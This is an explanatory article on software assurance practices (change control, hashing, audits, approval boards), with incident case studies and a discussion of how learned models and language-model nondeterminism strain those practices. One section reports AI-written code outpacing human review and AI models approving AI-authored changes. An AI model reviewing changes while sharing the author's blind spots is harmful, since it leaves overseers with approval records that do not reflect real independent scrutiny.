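# Software audits and change control as assurance for automated computation, and their limits for machine-learning systems

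## What do software audits, change control and release gates assure, and what do they assume?

Software assurance means building confidence, justified by evidence, that a computer system does what it should. Organisations need it wherever a program acts and nobody checks each result by hand, as in payroll, drug manufacture or railway signalling. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk while it operates within its defined scope. Under this definition, confidence comes in degrees and covers only the stated use. Audits, configuration and change control, risk analysis, and release gates supply much of the evidence for ordinary programs. Engineers developed these practices for software that people write line by line, but companies now also apply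 them to learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data.

### A written rule and a trained classifier

On an imaginary pharmaceutical line, a camera photographs every tablet and a program decides which ones to reject. At first the program applies a written rule that rejects a tablet if the largest dark area in its photograph exceeds 0.5 square millimetres. The rule catches specks of burnt material but misses a pale chip on a white tablet, so the manufacturer later replaces it with an image classifier, a learned model that sorts photographs into "accept" and "reject". This kind of replacement has real counterparts. *Product Inspection Methodology via Deep Learning* (2021) reports that rule-based defect detection performed weakly and explains how to connect a learned model to an existing inspection system. *Revolutionizing Pharma* (2024) describes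 using such models to find coating defects on tablets.

Training, rather than a programmer, produces the classifier's rule. The makers choose a mathematical structure with a large number of adjustable values, called weights, and collect photographs that experts have labelled good or defective. A training program feeds a photograph to the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over the photographs, the makers stop and fix the weights. If the weights stay fixed in use, the model is called static. The makers then run the model on a test set, which is a set of labelled photographs kept out of training, to estimate how well it performs. This process matters for assurance because, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out, the design of such a system determines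 how it learns but not what it will learn.

A language model is a learned model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment and adding it to the passage it was given. A company that builds a product on one often leaves the weights unchanged and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes whole systems that consist of a generic language model with specific prompts and perhaps the ability to press buttons on a screen. On the tablet line, such a model might draft the report on a rejected batch, and a manager could change its reports by editing one sentence of the prompt.

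### Four practices and their questions

Engineers divide a system into configuration items, the parts that they identify, version and control. On the tablet line these include the program, the 0.5 mm² limit, the camera's exposure setting and the operating system. The approved set of versions is the baseline. Configuration control keeps the running system identical to the baseline and detects unauthorised differences, but it does not test whether the approved system is any good. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019) also gives the practice a security purpose, since an undocumented component or a wrong setting can let an attacker in.

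Change control addresses whether a change was assessed. Someone proposes a change, and others assess it, approve it, test it, release it and record it. The Missouri Office of Administration prescribes nearly this sequence in its summary of the same guide, with approval before anyone implements the change. The assessment includes an impact analysis, in which engineers work out which parts and behaviours of the system the change can affect. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes figures that show why this matters. Of 3,140 medical-device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the agency attributed 242 to software failures. Most of those, 192, involved defects introduced by changes made after the product's first release. These figures are old and count only failures serious enough for a recall.

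Risk analysis assesses how bad a failure could be. Under the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), a manufacturer identifies the failures it can reasonably foresee, including unlikely ones such as a power cut, and assesses whether each could lead to a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If it could, the agency expects more evidence. Software that decides whether a product is acceptable, with little or no human review, is generally high-risk. The guidance applies to makers of medical devices, not tablets, but the same reasoning applies to the inspection line, and the guidance explicitly includes machine-learning tools.

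A release gate is a check that a change must pass before it is merged or released. It usually runs automatically in continuous integration, a service that rebuilds and retests a program whenever a developer submits a change. Many of its checks are regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether the program still passes them. Each test pairs an input with an expected result. For example, a photograph with a 0.6 mm² speck must produce a rejection, and one with a 0.4 mm² speck must produce an acceptance.

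In an audit, someone independent of the people who built a system examines the system, its records or its process against stated criteria. Audits often check the results of the other practices. An auditor might pick ten changes from last year, ask to see the approval and impact analysis for each, and compare the program in use with the approved copy. The FDA says that "self-validation is extremely difficult", but it accepts reviewers from inside the firm if they had no part in the design.

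### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Much of what an auditor finds in the files is evidence about the development process, such as signatures, review minutes, test plans and risk tables. Evidence about the product comes from running, measuring or reading the program. Safety standards for software lean heavily on the process. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for unsafe behaviour caused by malfunctions. The paper reduces its approach to the principle that enough rigour in development brings the remaining risk from software failure down to an acceptable level. The standard sets out 83 software methods and recommends them more strongly as the risk rises, but it does not centre on measuring how often the finished program errs.

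This preference exists because software fails differently from hardware. Hardware wears out, and engineers can count its failures per thousand hours of operation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause in the design and only a design change removes it. Engineers can learn little from a failure rate about where those causes lie. Testing alone will not find them all, because nobody can run a program of any size on every possible input. Rigorous work makes design faults rarer and easier to find, but a careful process is only indirect evidence of a good product, since a careful team can still build the wrong thing.

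Engineers guard against that with two separate checks. Verification asks whether they built the system to its specification. Validation asks whether the system is fit for its use, which includes whether the specification itself matches what users need. (Machine-learning engineers use the second word differently. As Staib, Williams and Wyn (2023), in *Applying GAMP® Concepts to Machine Learning*, explain, their "validation data" serve to compare and tune models during development, while the test set gives the unbiased estimate at the end.)

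Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells an old case in which the two checks would give different results. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as the catalyst valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the program left it open and the reactor overheated. The code did what its programmers had understood the requirement to mean, so it would have passed a check against their reading.

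*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) puts the relation into a formula, using definitions by the software researchers Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is the requirement, S is the specification of the machine, and D is the set of assumptions about the world around it. The symbol ⊨ means that if D and S both hold, R must hold too. For the tablet line, R is "no harmful defect reaches the packaging", S is the 0.5 mm² rule, and D includes "every harmful defect shows as a dark area larger than 0.5 mm²". Verification can establish that the program implements S. But if a tablet has a harmful chip that is pale, D is false and R fails, even though the program has no bug.

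### Five assumptions

The practices depend on five assumptions: someone can write the requirement down, a reviewer can read the artefact, the same input gives the same output, an engineer can trace a change's effects, and the tests represent real use. Ordinary software meets these assumptions imperfectly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects to treating machine learning as an entirely new kind of engineering, since traditional hardware and software also misbehave in ways that look like magic. A fair comparison is therefore between the classifier and real programs, including their faults.

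According to the FDA's guidance, nobody can validate software without a written requirement. The tablet rule easily meets this condition because its specification is a single sentence, although the larger requirement behind it (no harmful defects) was never complete. Shaw considers this normal, since real specifications are incomplete and change over time. The classifier presents a deeper difficulty because no one can state in pixels what a crack looks like under every angle and coating, which is why the manufacturer turned to examples. Salay and Czarnecki deny that a training set can replace the missing specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set covers only the cases that someone collected, with no guarantee that they are representative.

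The manufacturer can write down a performance requirement, such as "reject at least 99 per cent of cracked tablets and at most 1 per cent of sound ones". *Annex 22*, draft rules for AI in drug manufacture from PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, calls for measures of this sort, allows different criteria for different types of defect, and requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The classifier therefore meets the first assumption in part, because a written requirement can set how often it may err but not which tablets it will get wrong. This matters because, according to *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026), the main standards for AI and autonomous systems all assume that developers have derived requirements from identified hazards and attached metrics and traceable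 evidence to them.

A reviewer can read the tablet rule in a minute and see that it compares an area with a limit. The classifier's file is just as easy to open, but it contains a long list of weights, none of which means "crack" on its own. For Bloomfield and Rushby, the central difference is that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but must treat learned components as untrusted black boxes. This overstates how well engineers know large programs, which no one person has read in full, but a reviewer can still open the part in question and follow its logic.

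Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of losing readability, and the effect of losing a specification, by asking which of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply. They gave double weight to methods the standard highly recommends.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
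| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The percentages count methods and do not measure safety, and they depend on the two researchers' judgement of what each method needs. Even so, without readability, nearly all testing methods remain usable but most other verification methods do not, so assurance depends more on tests and less on inspection. Tests need a specification to check results against, and the classifier has only a partial one.

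The third assumption is that the program is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input. The tablet rule meets this assumption, and so, normally, does a static classifier, despite its reputation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats ordinary supervised models, those trained on labelled examples, as deterministic once training has ended. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) calls training itself highly non-deterministic, so a second run on the same photographs may produce different weights. The draft annex from PIC/S rightly treats "static" and "deterministic" as separate conditions, because a model can meet one without the other. A language model that picks its words partly by chance has fixed weights but gives varying answers. A classifier that updates its weights every night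 gives repeatable answers all day but may give different ones the next day. Ordinary programs can vary too, for instance when two threads use the same variable and the result depends on which gets to it first.

A learned program is therefore not necessarily unpredictable, but determinism alone does not make it predictable. Determinism guarantees the same verdict only for identical image files, and a camera never takes exactly the same photograph twice. When a speck measures 0.49 mm² in one photograph and 0.51 mm² in the next, the written rule also changes its verdict, but anyone can say in advance where it will do so. No one can find the classifier's boundary by reading its weights.

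Suppose the manufacturer tightens the rule's limit from 0.5 to 0.4 mm². The verdict changes for exactly those tablets whose largest dark area is above 0.4 and at most 0.5 mm², and an engineer can find them in the image archive before anyone approves the change. If the manufacturer instead retrains the classifier with 200 new photographs of cracks, the training program may shift every weight, and verdicts may change on speckled tablets that have no cracks. Running both versions on the same photographs reveals differences only for those photographs. Tracing a change's effects is imperfect in ordinary software too. The FDA warns that a small local change may have a large effect elsewhere. Shaw relays an example from a semiconductor plant, where an engineer changed data that his component collected for its own use, and other teams complained because their software had come to depend on it.

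The last assumption is that test results carry over to untested cases. A few photographs around the limit can test much of the written rule, because the tester has read the code and knows that a speck of 0.6 mm² and one of 6 mm² take the same path through it. The tester has no comparable basis for inferring how the classifier will treat one photograph from how it treated another. Its test set supports a statistical estimate instead, which holds only if the test photographs resemble those taken on the line. PIC/S therefore asks for test data that cover both common and rare variations, and for monitoring afterwards in case, for example, the lighting deteriorates. A failing lamp would also affect the written rule, since it darkens every photograph, but an engineer can work out the effect from the rule, which isn't possible with the classifier.

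Sources disagree about how much assurance a statistical estimate provides. Shaw holds that the statistical basis of machine learning cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* takes a black-box approach that requires the applicant for certification to be able to trace at least the model's structure, its settings and weights, and the data used to certify it. Shaw's objection is hard to answer for a component that must almost never fail. It has less force on the tablet line if people used to inspect the tablets, because they also missed some defective ones and the manufacturer can measure how many.

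## How is ordinary software kept in its approved state, and when does that fail?

Suppose customers complain about small dark specks, and the manufacturer tightens the tablet rule's limit from 0.5 to 0.4 mm². This changes a single character in the source code, but change control requires eight steps, each of which leaves something for an auditor to examine later.

### One change, from request to record

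A production manager files a request that gives the present limit, the proposed limit and the reason. The request receives a number that every later document repeats. For the impact analysis, an engineer searches the source code for every use of the limit and runs 100,000 archived photographs through both versions of the rule. The old limit rejects 1,200 tablets and the new one rejects 1,500. The 300 extra tablets all have dark areas in the expected range. But she also finds that a separate alarm stops the line whenever rejections pass 1.4 per cent, and the new limit would raise them from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. The alarm's code does not contain the 0.5 mm² limit, so she would not have found the connection with a text search alone. She adds a new alarm setting to the request.

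A second engineer, who wrote none of the change, checks that it does what the request describes. He reads the altered lines and confirms, for instance, that the rule still rejects areas above the limit but not areas equal to it. The quality manager then approves or refuses the change, based on whether the company wants it and accepts the remaining risk.

Separation of duties means that nobody can write, approve and install a change alone. It guards against fraud, since a programmer who wanted to divert money through a payroll system would need an accomplice. It also guards against honest mistakes, because authors checking their own work tend to see what they meant to write and overlook their errors.

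After approval, a build service translates the source code into a program that the inspection machines can run. It takes the source from the version-control system, which stores every revision, rather than from the engineer's laptop, where unreviewed edits might remain. Automated tests then run on that build. In these tests, the expected result for a 0.45 mm² speck changes from acceptance to rejection, and the other expected results around the limit stay the same.

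For the release, technicians install the program on one inspection machine and compare a shift's rejections with the prediction from the archive. If the two agree, they install it on the remaining machines. They keep the old version so they can restore it. The final record links the request, the analysis, the names of the reviewer and approver, the test results and the exact program installed. The new program, limit and alarm setting become part of the baseline.

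Much of this record comes from the audit trail, a chronological log of who did what. Software usually writes it automatically, which makes it more reliable than a form someone fills in at the end of the week. Its value depends on who can edit it. If administrators can delete entries, the trail is still good evidence of what other users did, but not of what the administrators did.

### Proving which version is running

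A label such as "version 4.2" is weak evidence of what a file contains, because anyone can put the same label on a different file. Engineers therefore identify files by a cryptographic hash, a short value that a published formula computes from the file's entire contents. The widely used formula SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character, such as 0.5 to 0.4, gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given file's hash.

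A monitoring program can hash the files on every inspection machine each night and compare the results with the baseline. A mismatch shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters, and a match shows only that the file is the approved one. The comparison covers only the files on its list. If the limit is stored in a settings database that nobody hashes, an operator can change it without causing a mismatch.

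Someone who can replace both the program and the recorded hash can defeat this check. A digital signature makes that harder. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives every inspection machine a matching public key. The manufacturer's release system computes a signature from the program's hash and the private key. A machine can check the signature with the public key and refuse a program that fails, but producing a valid signature requires the private key.

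A signature proves that the manufacturer signed those bytes, but the manufacturer may have signed the wrong bytes. In 2020 attackers inserted code into a network-management product while SolarWinds was building it, and the company then signed it and sent it to customers. Reviewers who read the source code could not have seen the addition.

Reproducible builds address this gap between the source people review and the program machines run. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly because the tools insert the current time or process files in a varying order. Engineers remove these variations and specify the exact version of every tool, so anyone who builds the same source gets an identical file. The manufacturer can then build the tablet program on two separately managed servers and compare the hashes. To avoid a mismatch, an attacker would have to corrupt both servers in the same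 way or corrupt a tool that both use.

Two classic audits examine the finished system, which can pass either one and fail the other. In a functional configuration audit, the auditor checks test evidence against the specification to establish that each item performs as required. In a physical configuration audit, the auditor checks that the item in use is the one the documents describe. For the tablet line, the functional audit would include evidence that a 0.45 mm² speck leads to rejection. For the physical audit, the auditor would go to each machine, read its program hash, limit, alarm setting and camera exposure, and compare them with the baseline.

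### What an auditor samples

Auditors of financial systems care about change control because it saves them from testing every calculation every day. If an auditor confirms in March that a program computes interest correctly, the result still holds in December as long as nobody has changed the program, its settings or anything it relies on. To find out whether unapproved changes could have happened, the auditor would typically collect evidence like this:

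| What the auditor takes | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| A sample of changes, drawn from the production system's own logs | A request, test results and an approval dated before the release |
| The names of each change's author, approver and installer | One person who filled all the roles |
| Every account that can install programs or edit live data | Developers, shared accounts and people who have left |
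| Emergency changes | Approval and review soon afterwards |
| The program now in use | A hash that matches the last approved build |

The source of the first list matters most. A change installed without permission has no request, so an auditor who samples from the file of requests will never select it. The auditor can find it by drawing the list from the production system and working back to the paperwork.

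Even then, a sample gives limited assurance. Suppose 5 per cent of a year's changes had no approval and the auditor picks 25 at random. The chance that all 25 had approval is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent. With a sample of 60, it falls to about 5 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal frequent lapses, but it is unlikely to find a single bad change. If one change in 400 went wrong, a sample of 25 would include it about 6 per cent of the time.

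### Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and Horizon

When a change causes harm despite these practices, the relevant control may have been missing, bypassed, or applied but ineffective. These failures need different remedies. A company can add a missing check, but if an existing check tests for the wrong thing, requiring another signature does little to fix it.

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a faulty software installation. It later settled a case over the incident with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to the market, to replace an old function called Power Peg that it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused the flag,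 a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.

Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started the old Power Peg function, which was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg. The server kept sending orders as a result, and in about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

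Before the incident, starting at about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the incident, staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. Reverting to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works under present conditions.

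Knight lacked the main control, since it had no written procedure for installing code on this system and did not require a second technician to check the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server. A physical configuration audit could also have found it, because the eighth server's program would have had a different hash from the programs on the other seven.

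Knight's own reviews of its controls had not revealed the gap. Its first assessment mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. In later reviews, Knight did not consider whether it needed controls over code installation or unused code. An auditor who tests only the controls on a list can find that each one works without discovering that an important one is missing.

The security company CrowdStrike had an elaborate release procedure but applied the full version to only some of its releases. Its Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. New sensor code went through several kinds of test, then to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could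 choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", files of patterns that help the sensor recognise new attacks, went out without those stages. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code.

On 19 July 2024 such a file crashed Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version from February, in which a definition listed 21 input fields but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Earlier pattern files did no harm because their 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. The July file had a specific pattern in that field, so the sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of its Windows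 sensors to be back online.

A program called the Content Validator had checked the file before release and wrongly passed it, because the check was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike already released code in stages, but it did not do so for this kind of change. Nobody had to bypass the procedure to release the file. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, staff relied on the March test, the validator and earlier files that had caused no trouble.

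Comparing hashes would not have prevented this failure, because the affected computers held exactly the file that CrowdStrike had approved. Customers' own change procedures did not help either, because the file came directly from CrowdStrike. The company had released data files like this one less carefully than code, although an error in either could stop a computer. It has since added a check on the number of fields and a safeguard against reading past the end of the list. It also now releases content updates in stages and lets customers decide when to accept them.

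Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, failed for years. The Post Office introduced it in 2000, and Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, who operated branches under contract, found shortfalls in their accounts that they could not explain. Mr Justice Fraser (2019) records in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that the Post Office maintained the system was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause. It attributed the discrepancies to carelessness, fault or crime by the subpostmasters. Courts convicted hundreds of people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

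Several of the questions before the High Court in 2019 concerned change and access control: whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, whether permission controls limited that ability, and whether the system kept a log of its use. The court found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch data without the subpostmaster knowing. An accurate total on a screen therefore did not prove what had happened at the counter.

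The accounting firm Ernst & Young had raised related concerns years earlier, after its audit for the year to March 2011. It recommended that the Post Office strengthen change management, separation of duties and the review of privileged access in systems that its suppliers ran. Privileged access lets support staff do things that ordinary users cannot, such as altering stored data directly. The controls over that access were ineffective, since staff could change a branch's records with permissions that came with their jobs. The audit detected weaknesses, but the Post Office kept defending Horizon's figures in disputes with individual subpostmasters.

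The purpose of a financial audit may be part of the explanation. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's accounts as a whole contain errors large enough to mislead their readers. A false shortfall of £20,000 would hardly affect the Post Office's national accounts, but it could ruin the person who had to repay it. An audit can therefore be adequate for the company's accounts and still provide poor evidence about one branch. This does not establish that Ernst & Young's audits were adequate even for their own purpose. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business and Trade* reproduces an answer in which the government said that the Financial Reporting Council, which investigates audit failures, knew of possible questions about the work and was monitoring the case.

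### Do approvals prevent bad changes?

In many organisations, a change advisory board, a committee from outside the development team, must approve important changes. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a report by Google Cloud's research group DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), found no evidence that approval by an external board or senior manager went with fewer failed changes. The report surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organisations deliver software. Those whose organisations required such approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. This is the best-known evidence against the view, held by defenders of these boards, that more scrutiny means fewer failures.

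The figure of 2.6 depends partly on how DORA defined performance. It grouped respondents by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from incidents and what share of changes failed. A board that meets every two weeks slows releases almost by definition, so part of the link with low performance is weak evidence about safety. The separate result on failed changes is more relevant to assurance, and it agrees with a finding in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by members of the same group. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book as reporting no correlation between external approval and the rate of failed changes.

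DORA also tested the explanation that more approvals slow releases and lead teams to save up changes into larger batches, which are riskier and harder to diagnose. It reports that the data supported it. This is plausible, since an engineer who releases one change at a time knows where to look when something breaks.

However, the survey cannot show that approval boards cause failures, because DORA questioned people at one point in time and used a statistical method based on correlation. It recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and acknowledges that the sample probably over-represents organisations familiar with its subject. Failures could also lead to stricter approval, since DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after failures. A company with fragile software might then have both a strict board and many incidents, even if the board prevented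 others.

The failure measure was also coarse. Respondents chose a band for their organisation, and the best band covered failure rates from 0 to 15 per cent of changes. If a board cut failures from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, its organisation would stay in the same band, but that cut would matter a great deal for software that controls a drug line.

A low rate of failed changes can still mean many incidents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed changes that a sample of British financial firms made in 2019. According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6 per cent of all changes and 3.8 per cent of major changes led to an incident. Both rates fall inside DORA's best band, yet the firms still had over 13,767 incidents from changes. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* quotes the regulator's finding that changes were the root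 cause of 24 per cent of high-severity incidents.

The FCA had doubts about approval boards too. Boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes in its data, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that some firms' boards had not rejected a single change. A board that never rejects anything offers little evidence that it could recognise a bad change, although a high approval rate does not prove that a board is useless, because people may correct weak proposals before submitting them. Board members may also be too far from the work, a pitfall listed in DORA's *Streamlining change approval*.

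However, the FCA found that firms with longer-standing governance arrangements tended to make more successful changes, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. This is also a correlation, and firms with older arrangements may simply be more experienced. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* also identifies weaknesses that another sign-off would not fix. It notes heavy reliance on manual testing and links over 20 per cent of incidents at firms' suppliers to changes.

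The case for formal approval is strongest where harm is severe and irreversible. As an invented example, suppose a manufacturer makes 50 changes a year and 2 per cent of them, or one a year, would cause serious trouble. An outside approver who catches one in five of these prevents one bad release every five years. If a bad release on the tablet line leads to a recall that costs €5 million, approval saves an average of €20,000 per change. For a website on which a bad change costs €5,000 to fix, it saves only €20 per change, which is less than the approver's time is worth, so one policy does not suit both. In either case, approval would lower the failure rate only from 2 to 1.6 per cent, a difference too small to show up in DORA's bands.

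DORA still recommends independent review, but by a colleague on the team. The colleague reviews every change before it enters the main version of the program, automated tests run alongside, and the platform records the approval. This meets the requirement that someone other than the author approve a change, though it would not always satisfy an auditor who needs a reviewer from outside the project. Someone who understands the code reads each change in detail, so a quality manager can concentrate on the few that could harm a patient. The double-check that Knight lacked was closer to this kind of review than to approval by a committee.

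### Review when AI writes the changes

Peer review depends on having enough reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes that have entered the main version of a program). The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

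Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

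The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also tripled. If the share without human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total became 3.1 times as large, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. By the same arithmetic, people wrote comments on about two-thirds more changes than before, but they could not keep up with the increase in volume.

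This shift did not obviously reduce quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop, not as proof that the code was equally good. Their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers a single company that was unusually well placed to benefit from AI, and developers were not randomly assigned to use it.

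The results do raise a problem for separation of duties. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. If one model writes a change and a similar model approves it, the record lists an author and a reviewer, but both may miss the same kind of error. An auditor who finds an approval for every sampled change would also need to know who or what gave it, and whether that reviewer has caught faults that the author missed. On the tablet line, the manufacturer could test this by inserting known faults into proposed changes, such as a limit of 4.0 mm² instead of 0.4 mm², and counting how many the reviewer catches.

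## Can a learned model be held in an approved state?

When the manufacturer switches from the written rule to the image classifier, a file of perhaps several million weights replaces the 0.5 mm² limit in the baseline. Technicians can store, copy and hash that file like any other. But the classifier's results also depend on how the software prepares the photograph, which libraries do the arithmetic and which processor they run on. The output of the language model that drafts the batch reports depends on even more factors.

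### What belongs in the baseline

| Configuration item | How a change in it can alter the result |
|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Relabelling 50 faint chips as defects changes what the next training run learns |
| Training code and settings | More passes over the photographs produce different weights |
| Random seeds (starting values for a random-number generator) | A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the photographs |
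| Weights | A new file is in effect a new model |
| Input preparation and decision threshold | Shrinking photographs to save time can erase a small speck |
| Numerical libraries and compiler | An update may add numbers in a different order |
| Hardware | A replacement processor may round differently |
| System prompt | One new sentence can change every report |
| Sampling settings | These control how much chance enters the choice of words |
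| Retrieval index (a searchable store of documents that the software adds to the prompt) | A report may cite a withdrawn procedure |
| Tools (other programs that the model can call) | A database query may start returning different units |

The first three items shape the weights and have no further effect until someone retrains the model. The others act every time the model runs, so a test result holds only for the combination of items that produced it. Prompt changes, for example, have harmed deployed products without any change to the weights. A company can easily overlook some of these items. Bradley observes in the trade article *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* that laboratories often miss changes to hardware and libraries because the IT department manages them, not the model's developers.

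### What a hash of the weights proves

A matching hash shows that the weights file is the approved one, as it does for any program. A hash check also catches changes made by quantization, which converts weights to a shorter number format so that a model runs faster or fits on a smaller machine. Engineers often do this and may still call the result the same model, but its weights differ and some of its verdicts may too. The baseline therefore has to contain the converted file, and the tests have to use it.

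A matching hash does not prove that the outputs are unchanged, because any other item in the table can alter them during inference, which means running a finished model. It also does not prove how the weights were trained. If someone left 200 photographs out of the training set, or added 200 that nobody approved, the resulting file would still have a valid hash.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

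A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it then picks one. Usually the software samples, picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers, because the calculated probabilities vary slightly from run to run.

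The variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format that language models commonly use. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 therefore gives 1.0 again, and so does adding 0.0027 to that. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1.0 then gives 1.0078.

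This would do no harm if the computer always used the same order. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the many parallel threads on a graphics processor, whose timing varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes that explanation. It describes a test that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. The company attributes most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the processor divides its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Yuan and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since they varied the batch size and the hardware.

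Thinking Machines Lab then measured the effect on whole answers by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores, and each later token depended on the text before it.

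Both of these answers are correct, but variation can also change test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy of one small model that writes out long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 questions, so each one changes accuracy by over 3 points. On a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about 1 point, which is still enough to obscure a one-point difference between an old version and a new one.

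The tablet classifier can largely avoid the problem. If each inspection machine processes one photograph at a time, on the same hardware and with the same libraries, the order of addition does not have to vary. The risk returns when a technician replaces a processor. A cracked tablet that scored 0.5001 against a threshold of 0.5 might now score 0.4999 and pass. The manufacturer can run the 100,000 archived photographs on both processors and check every tablet whose result differs.

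### The price of repeatable answers

To remedy this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the processor, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them.

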